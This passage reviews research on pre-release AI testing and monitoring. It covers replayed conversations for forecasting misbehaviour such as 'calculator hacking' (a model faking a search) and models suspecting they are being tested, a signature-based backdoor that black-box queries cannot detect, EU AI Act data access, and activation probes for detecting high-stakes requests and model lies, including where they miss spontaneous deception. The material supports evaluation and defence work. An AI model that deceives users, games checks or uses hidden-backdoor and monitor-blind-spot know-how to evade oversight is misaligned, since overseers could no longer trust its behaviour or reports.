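To measure realism, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue conversations it had begun, and compared the results with real conversations and six groups of traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other copies checked the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

| What the check found | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
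|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Model reasoned about how its work would be checked | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The middle row gives the range for alignment tests only. Tests of coding and mathematics showed no such reasoning, but the judges still recognised nearly all of them, mostly from the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

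By these measures, the replayed conversations are almost as natural as real ones. However, the comparison tested models continuing their own conversations. In normal use of the method, a new model continues a conversation that an older one began, and it might notice that the earlier answers aren't in its own style.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had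 access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared these forecasts with those from an older approach, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content had become at least 1.5 times more or less common between releases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the older approach did so in seven.

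Predicting exact rates was harder. In 11 of the 20 categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer than assuming no change from the previous model, but it was no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed, coming closer in eight of them.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment and found that most of the large errors remained, so those errors came from differences between the test software and the real product rather than from unrepresentative prompts. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

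Outside auditors can't repeat the procedure with the same data because OpenAI doesn't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute called WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. With 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better behaved 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

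An auditor outside OpenAI also can't read the models' full reasoning, which matters for behaviour such as deceiving the user. Without it, the average error with WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 for this kind of behaviour, though the difference could have been due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its conversations came from ChatGPT. WildChat still gives outsiders a rough idea of which faults are common.

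Rare faults remain a problem even with private data. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would probably miss it. They suggest replaying more of the kinds of conversations likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This works only if someone knows which kinds to choose, and old conversations may include no examples of how people will use a new model's abilities.

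### Backdoors that no feasible set of queries can find

Better prompts can't reveal every flaw in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, describes a way to add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the model, whatever queries it chooses.

The method uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature σ for any message m. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature is valid, but can't feasibly produce a valid one. Suppose the attacker divides every input x into two parts and treats one as a message and the other as its signature. In an image, the signature could sit in the faintest variations of the pixels. The altered classifier then gives

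h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen label, if σ is a valid signature for m

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

where h is the original classifier. The attacker can take any message and attach a signature to activate the backdoor. Everyone else gets the original classifier's answers.

Valid signatures are extremely rare among possible inputs. If a random signature has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a trillion random queries would have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of activating the backdoor. An adaptive investigator does no better, as in Srivastava's worst case, because an almost correct signature is still invalid and leaves the output unchanged.

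Even someone who has seen inputs that activate the backdoor can't use them to make new ones. This appeals to an attacker who wants to sell use of the backdoor without giving buyers the means to create new activating inputs.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most modern cryptography depends on it. The result also covers only testers with black-box access. A tester with the weights might find the part of the network that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim that this construction would hide it. They left open whether an attacker could use ordinary training to plant a backdoor that is undetectable in the weights and impossible for others to copy.

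Access to the training data might not help against this attack. The attacker can add the backdoor after training, so the data need not contain any poisoned examples, and reading them wouldn't reveal the backdoor. An auditor could, however, retrain the classifier on the data to get a version without the backdoor.

### Legal access to training data in the European Union

In the EU, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law, can inspect the data behind certain AI systems, so they don't have to rely on substitutes for the training data. The AI Act's consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires providers of high-risk systems to give these authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its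 task. It can be remote, for example through a programming interface, with security safeguards, and the authority must keep what it learns confidential.

Access to source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. In backdoor research the position is usually reversed, and the tester has the model but not the data.

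Article 74 doesn't mention model weights. An authority could therefore read the training data and still have trouble detecting a backdoor that an attacker had added after training. The article also doesn't specify whether the data "used for the development" of a high-risk system include the training data of a general-purpose language model it was built on. If they don't, an authority might see the few thousand examples used for fine-tuning but not the much larger dataset used to train the original model. The article gives hospitals, publishers and independent researchers no access.

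The EU amended the Act in 2026, which complicates the timing. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Act's general provisions began to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a delay for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems. Article 74 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already.

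Authorities probably can't make much use of it yet, because the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk obligations on uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement and border control, and August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety legislation.

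## Activation probes trained on synthetic text: measuring coverage

Tests before release can't include everything that users will later ask a model, so some developers also monitor models in use. One way to do this with little extra compute is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values, or activations, while the model processes a conversation. The probe flags conversations of a certain type, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers need labelled examples to train a probe, but real ones are often private or rare, so they usually have another language model write synthetic ones. The missing data here are the real conversations that the probe will monitor, not the monitored model's training data.

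### How a probe works

The simplest probe learns a list of weights w for the activations in one layer of the model. If xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and the conversation has n tokens, the probe calculates

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ + b )

where b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe flags the conversation if the score exceeds a threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that reliable detection required both a better design and more varied training data.

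In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. At first, a few words in them gave away whether the stakes were high, so a probe could learn those words instead of the stakes. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations and write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that could still be classified by such words.

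On chat conversations, medical notes and other text from outside the synthetic training set, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding 32 examples from the test datasets to the training data improved the probes, and the synthetic examples still helped when 256 of these were available. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. People who checked some labels by hand mostly agreed with them.

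### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

How many synthetic examples a probe needs depends mainly on what it has to detect, according to Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The experiments covered three tasks:

- **High-stakes:** whether much depends on the conversation. The four kinds are open-ended chats, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and requests to an agent that uses tools.
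- **Harmful:** whether the assistant's reply could hurt someone. The four kinds include decisions by an AI in an institution and advice on personal dilemmas.
- **Instruction:** whether the reply does what the user asked. Each of the six kinds has its own type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering an earlier question again.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them, mostly using the activations of a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. Each learning curve was then fitted with

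AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where n is the number of examples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches and k controls its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half the improvement. Its median was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful tasks but 164 for the instruction task.

Instruction-following might be harder to recognise, or its six kinds might have less in common. To find out, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind on examples of that kind alone, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind. Here, a dataset covers a kind of input if it includes examples of that kind, or if its examples of other kinds train the probe to recognise it.

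| Task and data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Ratio R | Gain kept without own kind | Transfer T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |
| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
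| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |

All figures are medians. R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the kind alone. T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

In the row for the instruction task with real data, a probe trained only on the kind it will be tested on needs 17 examples to get half its improvement, while a probe trained on all six kinds needs 75. The table gives R as 4.7 rather than 75/17, or 4.4, because Checkervarty calculated R for each kind before taking the median. If examples of the other kinds didn't help at all, only one example in six would be useful and R would be 6, so 4.7 means that they help only a little. Without any examples of its own kind, the probe keeps 51% of the improvement. A probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of only 0.59 on the others, not much better than guessing.

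The half-gain sizes for a single kind are small in every task, between 7 and 17. Checkervarty calculates that poor transfer between kinds explains 79% of the gap between the instruction task and the other two tasks on generated data, and 66% on real data.

### Predicting how much data a probe needs

Measuring T takes far less work than fitting learning curves, and it doesn't require real conversations. Checkervarty uses it to predict R for a task with K kinds:

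predicted R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This gives 1 when T is perfect and K when T is at chance. For the same row, the prediction is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. Multiplying by the 17 examples needed for a single kind gives a predicted half-gain size of 87, reasonably close to the observed 75.

The prediction is much worse with generated data, the only kind a tester without real conversations would have. Here the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20, or 3.0, and a half-gain size of 33, but the observed half-gain size was 117. T is higher on generated data in all three tasks. A single generator may signal good and bad replies in much the same way in every kind of conversation, which would make the kinds look more alike than they are.

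The predicted R was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 kinds on real data and 8 of 13 on generated data. The five predictions outside that range on generated data were all too low. For the kind in which the assistant answers an earlier question again, the rule predicted a ratio of 3.1 and the measured ratio was 32.

A factor of two is also an easy target when R normally lies between 1 and the number of kinds, which is four or six. Always guessing the midpoint (2.5 for four kinds and 3.5 for six) would have succeeded equally often without any measurement. T is more useful when used to rank tasks, as Checkervarty recommends. It ranked all three correctly on both generated and real data, although three is a small sample.

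### Generated and real conversations compared

The next table compares probes trained on generated conversations with probes trained on real development data. Checkervarty took the development data from the same public datasets as the test conversations. The ranges cover the four generators.

| Task | 80 generated | 80 real | 590 generated | Largest real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.91–0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.96 (590 examples) |
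| Harmful | 0.80–0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.95 (170 examples) |
| Instruction | 0.60–0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.97 (300 examples) |

For high-stakes conversations, 80 generated examples worked at least as well as 80 real ones, but for the instruction task, 300 real examples beat 590 from any generator. Generating more text of the same sort would probably not close that gap, because probes trained on generated examples of exactly the right kind levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84, while those trained on real examples of that kind reached 1.00. Changing the prompts helped more. Prompts written by a language model that had read the target conversations raised the final AUROC by up to 0.23.

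These comparisons overstate how well both kinds of data work. The real examples match the test conversations unusually well, and some of them contain template refusals or text rewritten by language models. For the probes trained on generated text, Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 real conversations per task to decide when to stop training. The generators' prompts also described each kind of test conversation. Without those descriptions, the instruction probes had an average AUROC of only 0.71 after 590 examples.

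A tester who has a few real examples can get some benefit from using a model to generate more. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with one to ten real spam messages and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real messages. Expanding it ten or twenty times gave worse results, apparently because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

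### Scripted text and the model's own output

A probe can also fail because the model it monitors didn't write the training text. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect lies, using either scripted answers from people and other language models or the monitored model's own answers. In all but the smallest models, probes trained and tested on scripted answers caught 90% of lies while wrongly flagging less than 3% of truthful answers. False positives rose sharply when such probes were tested on the model's own answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they flagged more than half of the truthful answers at the settings that caught the most lies.

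The model's own text isn't always the better training data, though. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the model's own answers did almost as badly on scripted ones. Performance seems to depend on whether the training text and the monitored text come from the same source.

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained the model's own lies by prompting it to deceive, which may differ from lying unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in a Llama model. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The difference was much larger when the probes also had to distinguish invented facts from omissions. Those trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous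 inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they classified nearly all honest answers correctly. Developers who train on instructed lies because they are easy to collect could therefore get a probe that rarely raises false alarms but misses many of the spontaneous lies it is meant to catch.

It matters less whether a monitor reads the activations from the original conversation or from a replay. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that read the original activations outperformed the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. The alternatives included replaying the same words in a different format or after an extra system prompt. Paraphrasing the conversation lowered AUROC more, from 0.96–0.98 to 0.87–0.91.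 This may be partly because a model can respond differently to the paraphrase, while the monitor still has to predict its response to the original.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports on a larger kind of monitor, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in part of the training modestly raised the monitor's score, from 0.244 to 0.274.

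### When success on synthetic data carries over

Researchers could see these failures because they had suitable data to test on. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, investigate when a classifier trained on synthetic data is guaranteed to work on real data. Their main condition is that the synthetic data must put some probability wherever the real data do. In symbols, with Q for the synthetic distribution and P for the real one, every set of inputs A must satisfy

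if Q(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0

The proof also assumes that the same input has the same label in both distributions, and that there is a limit to how much rarer any input can be in the synthetic data than in the real data. In the simplest case, no input is more than C times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data. A classifier's excess error on the real data (its error above the lowest that any classifier could achieve) is then at most C times its excess error on the synthetic data.

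Suppose questions about a supplied document make up 10% of real conversations but 0.1% of synthetic ones, so C is 100. A probe that gets every such question wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on synthetic data and 10% on real data. If the synthetic data contain no such questions, the synthetic error rate is zero however many examples the tester checks, and the real error rate is still 10%. Odunlami and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the two distributions are extremely close by a standard measure of distance.

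They demonstrated the worst case with images. Four generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions, producing 32,200 synthetic images. The researchers then trained classifiers on synthetic images with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. One classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on synthetic images, so testing it only on those would not have revealed its 99.25% error rate on real ones.

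Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too. For the best generator, synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error. Synthetic validation can therefore help choose between models, though it can't guarantee how well the chosen one will work.

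Ordinary training did fail in a simpler experiment with points on a plane. As the researchers moved the synthetic points away from the real ones, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real points rose to chance level. At one intermediate distance, some training runs still produced the best possible classifier while others did no better than chance.

Meeting the condition provides a guarantee, but a classifier can succeed even when the condition isn't met. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes kept 95% of their improvement on kinds of conversation missing from their training data. Odunlami and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for classifiers whose answers can't change abruptly between similar inputs. For these classifiers, a correct answer on a synthetic input also applies to real inputs close to it. A tester still has to know something about where the real data lie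 to use either guarantee.

### Testing a synthetic set with a few real samples

A tester with some real data can check directly whether a synthetic set is useful. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train one model on real data alone and another on the same real data plus the synthetic set. They then run both models on new real samples, one sample at a time, and record how much lower the second model's loss is on each. They aim to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

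The method treats the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each sample that the synthetic data help:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ · (d − 0.5))

Here μ is the size of the bet, and d is the improvement rescaled so that 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the largest possible gain. If the synthetic set is useless, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 10%. The tester can therefore check after every sample and approve the set once the gambler's wealth reaches 10 units, with at most a 10% risk of approving a useless set.

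Small improvements take many samples to confirm. If every sample showed a gain of 2% of the largest possible loss, d would be 0.51. With μ set to 1, the wealth would grow by 1% per sample and take about 230 samples to reach 10.

Tao and colleagues developed a faster version that works in batches. It randomly reverses the signs of the improvements in a batch and checks how often the resulting average is at least as high as the real one. It assumes that a useless set is as likely to help by a given amount as to hurt by that amount, and that adding synthetic data never makes the model worse on average. The 10% limit is not guaranteed if these assumptions are wrong, but in the experiments the share of useless or harmful sets that passed stayed below 10%.

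| Task | Average real samples used on useful sets | Useful sets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classification | 1,024 | 61% |
| Scheduling packets in a wireless network | 88 | 78% |
| Predicting radio signal maps | 227 | 51% |

The test can require more real data than the small amount that made synthetic data attractive. The classification models had only 100 real training examples, while the test used about 1,000, and a tester with that many more real samples might do better to train on them. The choice of score also matters. When Tao and colleagues judged the radio maps by how well they predicted the areas with a strong signal, the test approved 93% of the useful sets after an average of 40 real maps.

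The paper doesn't test the method on activation probes. The method measures average performance, which could be a problem for a probe that has to catch rare misuse. A kind of conversation that makes up 1 in 1,000 real samples would appear about once in a test of 1,024 samples, so a synthetic set that lacked it could easily pass.
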